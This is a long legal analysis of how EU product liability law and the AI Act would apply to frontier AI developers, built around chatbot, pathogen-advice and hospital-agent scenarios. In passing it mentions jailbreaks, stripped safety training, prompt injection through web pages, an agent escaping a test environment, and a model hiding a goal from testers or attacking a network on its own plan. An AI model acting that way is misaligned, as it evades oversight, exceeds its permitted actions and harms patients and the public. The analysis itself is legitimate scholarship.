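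Neither Article 55 nor the directive sets a deadline in days for responding to a jailbreak. The response times of rival developers would be good evidence of how long is too long, because they often face the same jailbreak in the same week. A developer's own incident policy might also commit it to a deadline. Article 7 of the directive removes a possible reason for delay, because it prevents courts from finding an earlier version defective only because an update exists.

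### Whether breaking the AI Act creates a presumption of defect

A breach of the AI Act could lead a court to presume that a model is defective. Under Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive, the court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product does not comply with "mandatory product safety requirements" intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. The developer then has to prove that the model was not defective. It is unclear whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are requirements of this kind.

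Claimants can point to the Act's resemblance to product safety law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "a product regulation that reaches the model", and reports that the Commission's guidelines treat offering access to a model through a programming interface as placing it on the market. The Act defines systemic risk partly by effects on public health and safety, so the deaths in the pathogen case are the kind of harm Article 55 is meant to prevent. Chambers and Partners' *The EU's approach to AI liability* expressly counts the AI Act's requirements among the mandatory requirements and makes no exception for general-purpose models.

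Developers can reply that most of Article 55 regulates their conduct and not the model. A company could fail to report an incident and still have a safe product. Freshfields draws this distinction, classing robustness and cybersecurity as product requirements, and documentation and risk management as process requirements. It doubts that breaching a process requirement can establish a defect. Yet it later gives failure to maintain a risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption. If one firm's short article supports both views, courts in different countries could easily disagree.

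The structure of the AI Act gives developers another argument. According to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*, legislators defined the Act's "high-risk" category partly by reference to existing product safety law, and general-purpose AI is a separate category. Reed Smith describes the Act as a source of mandatory safety requirements, but it is referring to the high-risk duties. Most frontier models are general-purpose models, and those duties apply only if someone builds the model into a system for a listed use.

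The presumption of defectiveness is probably best read as covering breaches of some duties but not others. Failing to mitigate a known danger should trigger it, because that leaves the model less safe. Weak cybersecurity should too, if it led to the injury. A late incident report should not. A missed evaluation is less clear, because an evaluation makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result, but treating a missed one as irrelevant would reward developers for not evaluating their models.

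On this reading, the presumption could help the families in the pathogen case more than the family in the chatbot case. The duties in Article 55 concern systemic risks, and a developer can argue that a single death does not fall under them. The chatbot family might do better with the EU's general product safety regulation, which recital 46 of the directive names as a source of mandatory requirements. According to Recital 166 of the AI Act, that regulation is meant to help keep AI products safe when they fall outside the high-risk category. The family would still have to persuade the court that the regulation covers a chatbot with no physical product.

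The code of practice is voluntary, so breaking it does not in itself breach a mandatory requirement. The Commission published it in July 2025 and most large providers signed it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The Commission's guidelines treat it as the route to presumed compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Following the code therefore helps a developer answer a claim that it broke the Act, but not a claim that its model was less safe than the public may expect. Article 11 of the Product Liability Directive exempts a manufacturer whose product is defective because the law required it to be that way, but it contains no general exemption for companies that obeyed the law.

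### Whether harmful text is a product

In the pathogen case, and often in the chatbot case, the model's output is text. Developers may object that text is information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product.

Developers can cite the KRONE ruling (C-65/20) of the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. According to the Court's press release, *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice* (2021), the advice was a service and the newspaper was merely its medium. The advice was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics, so the newspaper was not defective. The reader could still sue on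 other grounds, such as fault.

The pathogen case is uncomfortably similar to the newspaper case. The Court was dealing with advice about the use of "another physical item", and instructions for growing a virus are also advice about physical items. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* predicts that AI companies will rely on the ruling. It also suggests two counterarguments, that the newspaper case was much simpler and that a court might treat an AI model as a "related service", a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. The directive covers related services, such as live traffic data in a navigation system, although it does not cover services in general.

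A more direct answer is that a chatbot's text comes from the software itself, and the developer's training choices affect what it produces. Paper is different because the same sheet can carry good or bad advice. Under recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot has to execute to produce a sentence. The claimant should therefore argue that the defect is the software's missing safeguard, not an untrue sentence. This matters particularly in the pathogen case, where the instructions are dangerous because they are correct.

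The directive also treats some digital files as products rather than mere information. Under recital 16, a file is a product if it controls a machine to make a physical object, as a design for a 3D printer does. If a model writes a file that makes a laboratory machine assemble a piece of viral DNA, the developer will find it harder to argue that the model only provides information, as a newspaper does.

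It is uncertain whether courts will apply the directive to a chatbot's advice. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* devotes a supplement to whether the directive extends to social media and AI chatbots, while Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that induces a user to harm themselves as an example of what the rules cover. Bloomberg Law's seems the better view, since otherwise the directive would cover software in principle but exclude the main thing a chatbot does. The objection to covering advice hardly applies to agents, because an agent that shuts down a network has not given anyone advice.

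### Copies of one model

Millions of people can use the same model at once, so it matters whether each victim must prove the defect again. The Court dealt with a related problem in its Boston Scientific ruling (C-503/13). In 2005, the German importer of Boston Scientific pacemakers told doctors that a seal might degrade and drain the battery early, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery*. The importer supplied free replacements but contested German health insurers' bills for the surgery.

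The Court held that if products of the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court can classify all of them as defective without proof that each one has the fault. It relied on the vulnerability of the patients and on the "abnormal potential for damage" of such devices. The cost of replacing the pacemakers, including the operations, counted as damage that the producer had to pay for.

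This rule is less necessary for AI models than for pacemakers in one respect. A seal may fail in one pacemaker and hold in another from the same factory, but all copies of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are identical. If a safeguard is missing from one copy, it is missing from all of them. However, everything around the weights can vary, including filters, instructions and the tools that a business customer has connected. A developer will say that the claimant's version was therefore a different product from the one in an earlier judgment, and the ruling could help the claimant to answer that.

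But the ruling may not extend beyond medical devices. Recital 30 of the new directive adopts the idea using the example of life-sustaining devices, and it refers to a production series in which somebody has already proved a product defective. This is a narrower condition than a potential defect. A model's random variation adds another problem, because a flaw present in every copy may cause harm in only one conversation in a million. Even if a court treated every copy as defective, it would still have to decide whether the flaw caused this victim's injury.

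Another part of the reasoning could matter more for severe harm. In *Don't skip a beat*, Sanchez-Graells observes that the ruling makes a product's potential for damage relevant to the safety that users can expect. He thinks this significantly raises the financial risk for device makers and could price some patients out. By the same reasoning, a small chance of failure can make an AI model defective if the failure could kill thousands. Article 7 refers to the public at large, so a developer should not be able to avoid this result by arguing that the Court was considering danger to the patient who carries the device, not to strangers.

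The Court's decision on surgery costs is less likely to carry over to frontier models. It made a company pay for removing a danger before it could kill the patient. A similar rule for AI would strengthen deterrence, because developers would have to pay for near misses long before a catastrophe. But removing a chatbot does not require surgery, and businesses that spend money on disconnecting a dangerous agent have no claim under the directive.

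### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer with a defective model can still escape liability through the development-risk defence in Article 11 if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) explains how demanding this defence is. The British version depended on what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. It lost, partly because it could not cite any British judgment that had applied the law that way. But the Court read the defence strictly, holding that it depends on the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", regardless of the industry's usual practice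 or what the producer knew.

The knowledge must also have been accessible, so a developer need not have known about a discovery that a rival kept secret. It would have much more difficulty arguing that its own unpublished research was inaccessible. The Court left the details of accessibility to national courts, and those details could decide a case about AI, because companies do much of the leading AI research in private.

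The developer of a hosted model can also lose the defence over time, because Recital 52 refers to knowledge during the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. If researchers find a way in March to detect a defect, the developer can hardly call it undiscoverable when it injures someone in June. Read literally, the recital might even defeat the defence against claims from people injured in January, although a court may consider that unfair.

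The defence is hard to apply to misalignment because developers have warned that their models might act against human intentions. If a general warning is enough to make every later failure discoverable, the defence is almost no use to them. It could often succeed if the court instead asks whether the specific flaw in the specific model was discoverable. The directive refers to discovering "the defectiveness", which does not settle how specific the knowledge must be.

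An English case from 2001, A v National Blood Authority, supports a strict approach. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when doctors knew about the risk but could not test individual bags for it. The High Court held that the development risks defence was unavailable once the risk was known. The judgment does not bind courts in the EU, and a German or French court could consider a warning that AI might one day misbehave much vaguer than a known infection in the blood supply.

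Some failures should be outside the defence on either approach. After the Hugging Face incident, no developer can credibly say that it was impossible to foresee an agent breaking out of a test environment. The same goes for jailbreaks of a published type and for behaviour that appeared in the developer's own test records. These failures are outside the defence even if nobody knows how to fix them, because it protects a developer only when the defect could not be discovered. If no one can make a model reliably resist jailbreaks, the developer has to argue under Article 7 that the public cannot expect such resistance. The claimant can answer that the developer did not have to release the model.

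Other failures are better candidates for the defence. A model might behave well in every known test, then act on a hidden goal in a situation no tester thought to create. Agents from several companies might interact in a way that causes a failure none of them shows alone. An attacker might invent a kind of jailbreak unrelated to any earlier one. In each case, the developer would have to prove that no accessible method could have revealed the defect, which would probably require opening its safety testing to the court.

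The hidden goal is the most troubling of these, because a developer could escape liability for the kind of failure that makes misalignment frightening. The defence also gives developers as a group a slight reason not to publish better methods for detecting hidden goals, because a new method would make more defects discoverable, including those in the publishing company's own models.

Member states can close this gap. Article 18 lets them keep existing rules that deny the defence, if they notify the Commission by December 2026. They can also introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of product, if the rules are proportionate and serve a public interest such as security or health. A government has to notify the Commission of its proposal and then wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. The AI Act's class of models with systemic risk would be a convenient category, because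 the Act already presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

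## Causation and responsibility when someone misuses the model

Under Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a claimant who has proved that a model was defective must still establish that the defect caused the damage. Showing that someone used the model is not enough. For example, if an attacker who caused an outbreak had used a chatbot only to translate emails to a laboratory supplier, the chatbot contributed to the outbreak, but its lack of a filter for virology questions did not.

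### Getting evidence from the developer

The developer usually holds the most useful evidence, such as records of conversations, test results and staff messages about known weaknesses. Under Article 9, a claimant can ask the court to order the developer to hand it over. The claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which is much less than proving it. For the family in the chatbot case, the conversation on the victim's phone and a medical report might be enough. The families in the pathogen case would need evidence connecting the attacker to a particular model, and perhaps only the police have it.

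The court can order only the disclosure that is necessary and proportionate. Under recital 42, this can include documents that the developer has to create from evidence it already holds, so a court could order a readable timeline instead of raw server records. Trade secrets do not automatically excuse the developer from disclosure, because the court can restrict who sees the documents or accept redacted copies. The developer can also request evidence from the claimant, such as the rest of the victim's chat history.

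Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. In the pathogen case, such disclosure could matter more than anything in the developer's files, because the police, a cloud company or the firm that built the app may hold the records.

If the developer does not disclose the evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the model was defective. The developer can rebut this by proving that the model was safe enough, although that would be difficult while withholding the relevant records. The presumption covers only the defect, so a developer that withholds its logs does not automatically lose on causation, even though the logs might have shown it.

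### When courts must presume a causal link

Two other rules in Article 10 deal with causation. Under the first, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. According to recital 47, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. The chatbot family could benefit if several users had already harmed themselves after the same safeguard failed. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence of another cause, for example that the victim had decided on self-harm before opening the app. In the pathogen case there may be no similar cases, so this rule gives the least help to victims of the first disaster of its kind.

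The second rule applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, particularly because the case is technically or scientifically complex. The court must then presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty is excessive but does not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works. A developer can respond that the case is not so difficult, perhaps because the chat logs are in plain language, or produce evidence that something else caused the harm.

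These rules go further than earlier case law. In a 2017 ruling on a hepatitis B vaccine, the Court of Justice let French judges infer a causal link from strong circumstantial evidence, but it did not allow a rule requiring them to do so whenever certain facts were present. Article 10 now requires the presumption when its conditions hold, though the developer can still rebut it. The change may be especially large in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, not just likely. CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) says the reform could profoundly change how parties prove these cases in France, depending on the national law and how judges apply it.

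### What the model added in the pathogen case

Suppose investigators find that the attacker got detailed laboratory advice from a model whose safeguards were defective. The developer will argue that the same advice was in published papers. The court must then ask what would have happened if the safeguards had worked. If the attacker would have found the advice in a library the next day, the defect made no difference to whether the attacker got it.

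Whether the model's advice caused the harm will often be a matter of probability. Suppose that an attacker has a 20% chance of success without the advice and a 30% chance with it, and that anyone who would have succeeded alone would also succeed with help. Of every 30 successful attacks with the advice, 10 would have failed without it. If an attack causes an outbreak, there is therefore a one in three chance that working safeguards would have prevented it. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject every family's claim. The claims would meet that standard only if the advice more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

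The rule for excessively difficult cases does not obviously help the families. It lowers the standard to "likely" without defining the word, and a one-in-three chance is not likely in ordinary language.

French courts might take a different approach. Wagner (2024) notes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that they compensate people for the loss of a chance in product liability cases. He regards this as a form of proportional liability, in which the defendant pays according to how much it increased the risk. Under this approach, each family would receive a third of its loss.

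The proportional approach deters much better. At the illustrative figure of €1 billion for 10,000 deaths, advice that raises the chance of an outbreak from 20% to 30% adds €100 million of expected harm per attempted attack. Under the proportional approach, the developer pays a third of €1 billion in the 30% of attempts that succeed, so it also expects to pay €100 million per attempt. Under the all-or-nothing approach, it expects to pay nothing. If the advice instead raised the chance from 20% to 50%, the all-or-nothing approach would cost the developer €500 million per attempt, although the advice added only €300 million of expected harm. However, the lost chance in French cases is usually a patient's chance of recovery, and courts might not extend the doctrine to a stranger's chance of avoiding exposure to the virus.

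The developer's own tests could be the best evidence of what the model added. Some developers have compared novices who have access to a model with novices who have only the internet. If the novices with the model did twice as well, the claimants would cite the result. But writing a good plan doesn't show that someone could make a working virus, and results from novices might not apply if the attacker was a trained biologist.

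A developer might also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model with equally weak safeguards. That argument should carry less weight than the one about the library, because two developers could each use it to escape liability by blaming the other. Courts generally try to avoid that result when two wrongdoers could each have caused the same harm.

### Which model the attacker used

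The families first have to identify the model. An attacker might split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions and put them to several models under different names. If the models run on the developers' servers, any logs the developers kept may show which ones the attacker used. If the attacker ran a downloaded model at home, the only record may be on the attacker's computer.

France and Germany have rules for some cases where it is unclear who caused the harm. In 2009, the French Court of Cassation considered claims by women who were ill and whose mothers had taken DES, a hormone drug that two companies sold. Once a woman had shown that DES caused her illness, each company had to prove that its product had not caused it. Section 830 of the German Civil Code makes each of several participants liable if nobody can tell which of them caused the damage.

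These rules could help if the attacker must have got the crucial advice from one of two defective models. They help much less if the other possible source is a textbook, whose publisher is not liable.

### Whether a crime breaks the causal chain

Under Article 13, a court may not reduce or disallow a manufacturer's liability because a third party's act also caused the damage. The 1985 directive prohibited only reducing it. Adding "disallow" makes it harder to argue that an attacker's crime removes the developer's liability altogether. The German government's bill, on which the Bundesrat commented in January 2026, provides only that liability "is not reduced". German courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as possible, so the omission of "disallow" should not matter much.

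A larger difficulty is that Article 13 applies only if the defect was itself a cause of the damage, and the directive doesn't define causation. A developer can argue that the attacker's free decision to kill people was the only cause that counts in law. National courts will have to decide whether to accept this argument, subject to guidance from the Court of Justice.

German courts ask whether the defendant's conduct made the kind of harm that occurred appreciably more likely, and whether the rule the defendant broke was meant to prevent such harm. In a 1972 Federal Court of Justice case, impatient drivers went around a road accident and damaged the pavement and cycle path. The court held that the person who caused the accident did not have to pay for that damage, because the other drivers had freely chosen to cause it and traffic rules are not meant to protect pavements from such drivers.

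Wagner says that German and French courts both limit liability to the harms a safety rule is meant to prevent, though they use different names for this limit. In his example, a car maker that breaks emissions rules should not have to pay for ordinary traffic accidents involving its diesel cars. The same reasoning favours the families in the pathogen case, since a safeguard against bioweapons advice exists because somebody might want to commit this crime.

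In French law, a third party's act frees the defendant completely only if it amounts to force majeure, which broadly means that the defendant could neither foresee nor prevent it. The Court of Cassation accepted this defence from the national railway in 2018, after a man pulled a stranger off a station platform into the path of a train. A frontier developer would find it hard to call a biological attack unforeseeable if its own safety framework discusses one. It could still say that no safeguard would have stopped the attacker, but that amounts to arguing that the model was not defective or that the defect made no difference.

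The crime is therefore unlikely to break the chain of causation in either country if the model gave help that its safeguards should have blocked. Recital 55, which treats hackers in the same way, supports this view. The case is harder if an attacker used the model in a way that nobody had thought of. Wagner reads the directive as limiting liability to reasonably foreseeable harm, and a German court might well reach the same result through its own rules on causation.

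If the chain of causation holds, the developer can owe the families full compensation. The attacker is also liable, but is probably dead, in prison or penniless, so the developer's right to recover from the attacker would be worth little. This makes Article 13 one of the most important provisions for deterring misuse. Without it, a court might assign 95% of the responsibility to the attacker and make the developer pay only 5% of the compensation.

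Article 13 does, however, let courts reduce or disallow liability when the victim was at fault. In the chatbot case, a developer could argue that the user deliberately tricked the model into giving dangerous advice, though a court may be reluctant to blame someone in severe distress. A developer could hardly ever make this argument in the pathogen case, because almost none of the victims used the model.

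### When an agent acts outside its instructions

In the agent case, there may be no criminal, but other people's mistakes can still contribute to the harm. The hospital might have ignored a security update, or a business customer might have given the agent an administrator's password. Both count as acts of third parties in an injured patient's claim, so the developer of a defective agent remains fully liable to the patient.

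The families have to prove that the agent's defect disabled the network and that the network failure killed the patient. The developer's logs are the main evidence of what disabled the network. They can contain the commands the agent sent, the reasoning it wrote down and any alerts from the developer's monitoring. The hospital's records may show only that commands arrived from an outside address.

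The logs can also help distinguish misalignment from misuse. A customer might have told the agent to attack the hospital, or a hacker might have hidden an instruction in a web page that the agent read. If the logs contain neither instruction, it becomes much more likely that the agent pursued a plan of its own. Under Article 13, the developer of a defective agent can be liable in all three cases, but the cause affects what the defect was and who else has to pay.

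Whether the outage caused a patient's death is a medical question, and the agent's logs are little help with it. A patient in intensive care might have died even if every computer had worked. If a ventilator stopped, a court could easily treat the death as typical of the defect and presume that the defect caused it. If the outage merely delayed a scan by four hours, the family may need experts to say whether an earlier scan would have saved the patient.

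Bertolini doubts that courts can sort out such cases at a reasonable cost, because people and AI systems increasingly work together and several parties may each be partly responsible. He proposes strict liability for one operator, defined as whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it. This would make most disputes over disclosure and presumptions unnecessary. But in the agent case, that operator might be the business customer and not the frontier developer. The families would have a simpler claim, but the company that trained the model would pay only if the operator could recover the money from it through a contract or a further lawsuit. Bertolini suggests that a law could instead refer to both the provider and the deployer, which would avoid this problem but be less simple.

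### Whether disclosure rewards good records

A developer has a legal reason to keep good logs, because they can prove that its model refused the dangerous request or that the attacker's account was inactive at the time. Missing logs can also count against the developer, since under recital 46 courts should presume a defect if a product lacks the means of logging that the law requires. However, the AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, not for general-purpose models as such.

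The law firm Shoosmiths advises companies to keep detailed records of product performance and AI decision-making. Reed Smith, another law firm, warns that a company may face a presumption of defect or causation if it cannot show that it followed EU cybersecurity rules on handling vulnerabilities.

But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If a developer never recorded a conversation, or deleted it under its normal policy a year before the claim, it has nothing to disclose and has not obviously failed to comply. Some business customers ask developers not to keep their data, and data protection law discourages companies from storing personal data indefinitely. A developer could therefore choose a short retention period for legitimate reasons and benefit from it in court.

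The same problem affects internal research. A memo reporting that a new jailbreak defeats the biological safeguards may help the company fix them, but it could later help claimants prove their case. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise employees to report such findings by phone. The AI Act limits the temptation to avoid written records by making developers of the most capable models evaluate them and document the results, but it does not require anyone to record every concern.

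Disclosure rules probably reward developers for keeping records that the law already requires, but do little to encourage them to keep others. A developer that deletes its logs risks strengthening the claimant's argument that proof is excessively difficult, but the claimant must still show, perhaps without any logs, that the defect was a likely cause. Legislators could improve the incentive by requiring developers to keep, for a fixed time, certain records such as conversations that their own filters flagged as possible weapons development.

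The German government seems to expect few disputes over disclosure. Its bill estimates that the new disclosure rules will cost companies a total of about €26,000 a year and the state courts about €35,000. The cost of a single dispute over a frontier model's logs could exceed both figures.

### Who pays in the supply chain

Many people use a frontier model through another company's product. Suppose a software firm builds a hospital scheduling agent on a frontier model, and the agent disables the hospital's network. The firm is the agent's manufacturer, and the model is a component of the agent.

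Wagner explains that the manufacturer of the finished product is liable for every component in it, while a component maker is liable only for its own part, including how that part interacts with the rest. If a flaw in the model made the agent defective, Article 12 makes the two companies jointly and severally liable, so a family can collect the full amount from either, but not twice.

Under Article 11, the model developer is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the product's design or to the software firm's instructions. It might succeed if the firm had switched off the model's safeguards, or had connected the agent to life-support equipment with no human check. The software firm would then bear the liability. If the model ignored a clear instruction to stay away from that equipment, the developer would probably be unable to prove that the firm's design was to blame.

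The developer's liability is less clear if a company builds the model into a product without permission. Wagner says that the maker of a component or related service is liable only if it controlled the integration ("No control, no liability"). The directive's text is less protective than that. Article 8 seems to refer to control by the finished product's manufacturer, and the German bill words the condition that way. Under recital 36, victims can also sue a component's maker if the component was added outside the product manufacturer's control, as long as the component is itself a product. A model is software and therefore a product, so its developer should not count on Wagner's reading.

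The developer's responsibility for other companies' tools is narrower. According to recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. A developer whose agent can connect to thousands of outside tools is therefore not automatically responsible for a fault in one of them, but it can be responsible if it presents that tool as part of its own product.

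A company that has paid the victims can seek repayment from the other under national law. In the German bill, the split depends mainly on how far each of them caused the damage. Companies can also settle the split by contract. A frontier developer could require every business customer to cover any product liability claims, and Shoosmiths advises manufacturers to check that their contracts with component suppliers contain suitable warranties and remedies. Article 12 lets small software companies agree with the manufacturer of the final product that it will not seek repayment from them, but frontier developers are too large to use that provision.

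These contracts do not bind the victims, so they protect the developer only as far as the business customer can pay. A software firm worth €5 million can cover the developer's share of the damages for one wrongful death. If the claims come to €500 million, the families will turn to the developer, and the firm's promise to repay it will be nearly worthless. Contracts can therefore pass on most routine claims but leave the developer exposed to the largest ones, which helps deter severe harm unless the customer is itself a very large company.

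### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can run and change the model on their own machines. The exemption for non-commercial open-source software could cover a university that did this, but Wagner stresses that it protects such suppliers, not the software. A company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for the whole product, including the model. If the exemption applies to the university, victims can claim only from the company.

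A large company that gives away its weights cannot rely on the open-source exemption so easily. Free supply still counts as supply on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. Giving away a model to attract customers to paid services looks commercial, although it falls outside the recitals' clear cases, which involve payment or personal data. The licence also matters, because Recital 14 describes open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, and some model licences restrict these freedoms.

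Suppose someone removes the safety training from a downloaded model. A business that sells the altered model counts as its manufacturer if the change is substantial, and Wagner argues that any change affecting a product's safety features should count as substantial. The business can then avoid liability only by proving that the defect was in a part it had not affected. But a hobbyist who posts the altered model online for free, or an attacker who alters it for private use, is not acting commercially and so does not become a manufacturer under the directive. They may be liable under ordinary national law, but are unlikely to have much money to pay damages.

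The families would then seek compensation from the original developer, which will say that the model was safe at release and that somebody else created the defect. To use this defence under Article 11, the developer must prove that the defect probably did not exist at release. The families can answer that it did, because the developer released a model whose safeguards anyone with modest skills could remove. If the court agrees with the families, the hobbyist's or attacker's change counts only as the act of a third party, and the developer remains fully liable under Article 13. If the court disagrees, the families can recover only from the hobbyist or attacker, who cannot pay.

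Even with a favourable ruling on that point, the families would still have trouble getting evidence. The original developer has no logs of what people do with downloaded copies, so it has little to disclose about the attack. A developer that hosts its model can detect and block attackers, but it also creates records that connect it to the harm. The directive may therefore make it harder to prove a case against a developer that gives up control of a dangerous model than against one that keeps it.

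## How long claims take and who can bring them

A developer that would lose in court pays nothing if nobody sues in time or nobody can afford to sue. In the chatbot case, one bereaved family has to find a lawyer and wait several years. In the pathogen case, 10,000 families must do the same unless someone sues on their behalf.

### Time limits

Article 16 of the EU's Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to start proceedings. The period begins only when the person knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. If the police take four years to work out which model an attacker used, the families' three years will normally start after that. National law can also pause the period, as German law does during settlement talks.

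Article 17 adds an outer limit that runs whether or not anyone knows about the defect. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product first reached the market, unless the injured person has already sued. The limit is 25 years if the victim could not sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to appear. The 1985 directive had no such extension.

Frontier developers often replace a model within months, and each new model is probably a new product with its own ten-year period for claims. This is less clear for a chatbot that keeps its name while the model behind it changes. A developer might argue that the product is the app, which it launched years earlier. The claimant would answer that a new model is a substantial modification, which restarts the period.

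The ten-year limit should be long enough for a model that runs on the developer's servers and is retired after a year or two, but it may be too short for one that people can download. If a developer publishes a model in 2027 and an attacker uses it in 2038 to make people ill, the victims' families have no claim under the directive. The 25-year limit does not help them, because it covers injuries that are slow to appear and the victims fell ill soon after the attack. The same applies if an agent released in 2027 hides malicious code in a hospital's systems and the code does nothing until 2039, because the injuries would still appear soon after the code ran.

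### Who pays for a lawsuit

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) put lawyers' fees at €500 to €40,000 for a product liability claim that goes to court, and at up to €25,000 for one settled out of court. Those figures exclude expert witnesses, and a family would almost certainly need one to explain why a model's safeguards failed.

In most member states, the loser also pays at least part of the winner's costs. Suppose a family has a 60% chance of winning €30,000 and a 40% chance of paying €50,000 for both sides' lawyers and experts. Its expected loss of €20,000 exceeds its expected gain of €18,000, so it would be sensible to drop the claim even though it would probably win.

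Health insurers are in a much better position to sue. After an outbreak, one insurer might have paid thousands of treatment bills and could hire experts once for all of them. German health insurers pursued the pacemaker claims against Boston Scientific, and an insurer could easily be the first serious claimant in the pathogen case. It would recover only the treatment costs, but a judgment that the model was defective would encourage families to sue for their other losses.

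The third possibility is a representative action, in which a qualified body, usually a consumer organisation, sues on behalf of many consumers. Directive (EU) 2020/1828, the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to allow such actions for compensation and for court orders to stop a practice. Recital 29 of the product liability directive leaves this route open. Consumers normally pay none of the costs if the action fails, and the time limits for their own claims pause while it is pending.

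The Representative Actions Directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so not every victim can benefit from it. A patient who dies when an AI agent disables a hospital fits that definition. A nurse who catches the disease at work may not, although the Product Liability Directive gives the nurse the same right to compensation as anyone else.

### Group claims in Germany and the Netherlands

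Member states can choose whether consumers have to join a representative action (opt-in) or are part of it unless they leave (opt-out). Germany chose opt-in, and consumers there have until three weeks after the end of the oral hearing to enter their claims in a public register. In the Netherlands, an action for damages covers everyone affected who lives in the country, except those who opt out. Consumers who live in a different member state from the court must always opt in, so nobody can bring an opt-out action for the whole EU.

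The difference is largest when many people each lose a little, as when an agent does €300 of damage in each of a million homes. The developer faces a claim for €15 million if 5% of the owners register, but nearly €300 million if the action covers all owners by default and few opt out.

The choice matters less when people die, because families with large losses have good reason to register or sue on their own. Deaths and injuries are also hard to combine in a single German action for compensation, because the consumers' claims must be essentially similar. A German consumer body could instead ask the court to decide only the shared questions, such as whether the model was defective, but each family would then have to claim its losses separately.

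A consumer organisation may not be able to afford to sue a frontier developer, even with a strong case. Commercial funders can pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. The Representative Actions Directive lets member states decide whether to allow this. Those that do must make sure that the funder does not steer the case and is not a competitor of the defendant, so one AI company could not finance an action against another.

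Germany bars an action if the funder is promised more than 10% of what the defendant pays. Dutch law sets no fixed percentage, but the court checks that the organisation controls the litigation. Germany's opt-in rule makes its cap more of a deterrent to funders, because fewer claimants means a smaller payout. Many funders would be attracted by a tenth of €300 million, but if the payout were only €15 million, their share might not cover the cost of a long technical case and the risk of losing it.

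### How people used the 1985 directive

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) found 798 court claims across 28 member states between 2000 and 2016. The annual number rose from 30 to 59. Claimants won 476 of the cases, or about 60%. Those who lost usually could not prove the defect (102 cases) or its link with the damage (67 cases). Only 12 claims failed because of the development-risk defence, 14 because of the three-year limit and four because of the ten-year limit. The European Commission acknowledged in 2022 that the low figures for time limits are somewhat misleading, because people tend not to bring claims that are obviously too late.

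Hardly any of these cases resembled a claim against a frontier developer. The evaluation identified 21 cross-border cases and none about a product from outside the EU. It found one claim for lost data without material damage, in which a Bulgarian claimant sought about €800 for files on a faulty hard disk. He lost because he could not prove that the files had ever been on the disk.

The true number of claims was certainly higher. The researchers relied on legal databases that varied by country, and the French ones left out first-instance judgments. For the 2022 assessment, consultants counted recent judgments in five countries and assumed that the higher-court cases in three of them were about a tenth of the total. They scaled the results up by population and estimated 209 to 452 court cases a year in the EU. Industry associations and lawyers told them that six or seven times as many claims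 end in settlements, which gives another 1,255 to 3,165 settlements a year. Both ranges depend heavily on experts' guesses.

The 60% success rate covers only people who made a claim, so it is a poor guide to a typical victim's chances. The Commission found no data on how many people defective products kill or injure in the EU, so nobody can calculate what share of them receive any compensation.

The Commission expected the reform to increase compensation across all industries by between €0.34 million and €65.67 million a year. Even the upper figure is small for a market of about 450 million people. But the forecast covers routine claims, and the pathogen case, at the illustrative €1 billion, would cost as much as 15 years of additional compensation at the upper estimate. The record of the old regime is therefore good evidence that everyday injuries put little pressure on manufacturers, but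 almost no evidence about disasters.

### The PIP breast implants

A European dispute over breast implants illustrates how long mass claims can take. In March 2010, French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled its implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants since 2001, and Le Quotidien du Médecin put the number of victims at 400,000. Because the company went into liquidation, many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality management.

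In November 2013, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. TÜV had to pay €5.8 million to 1,700 women. In July 2015, an appeal court found that TÜV had done nothing wrong, and the women whom Le Quotidien du Médecin had described as compensated were told to pay back the money. France's highest court overturned that decision in October 2018 (Medical Xpress, 2018).

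Other women had sued in the meantime. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence announced that it had upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each, for anxiety, to 13,456 women, or about €40 million in total (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had the implants TÜV had certified.

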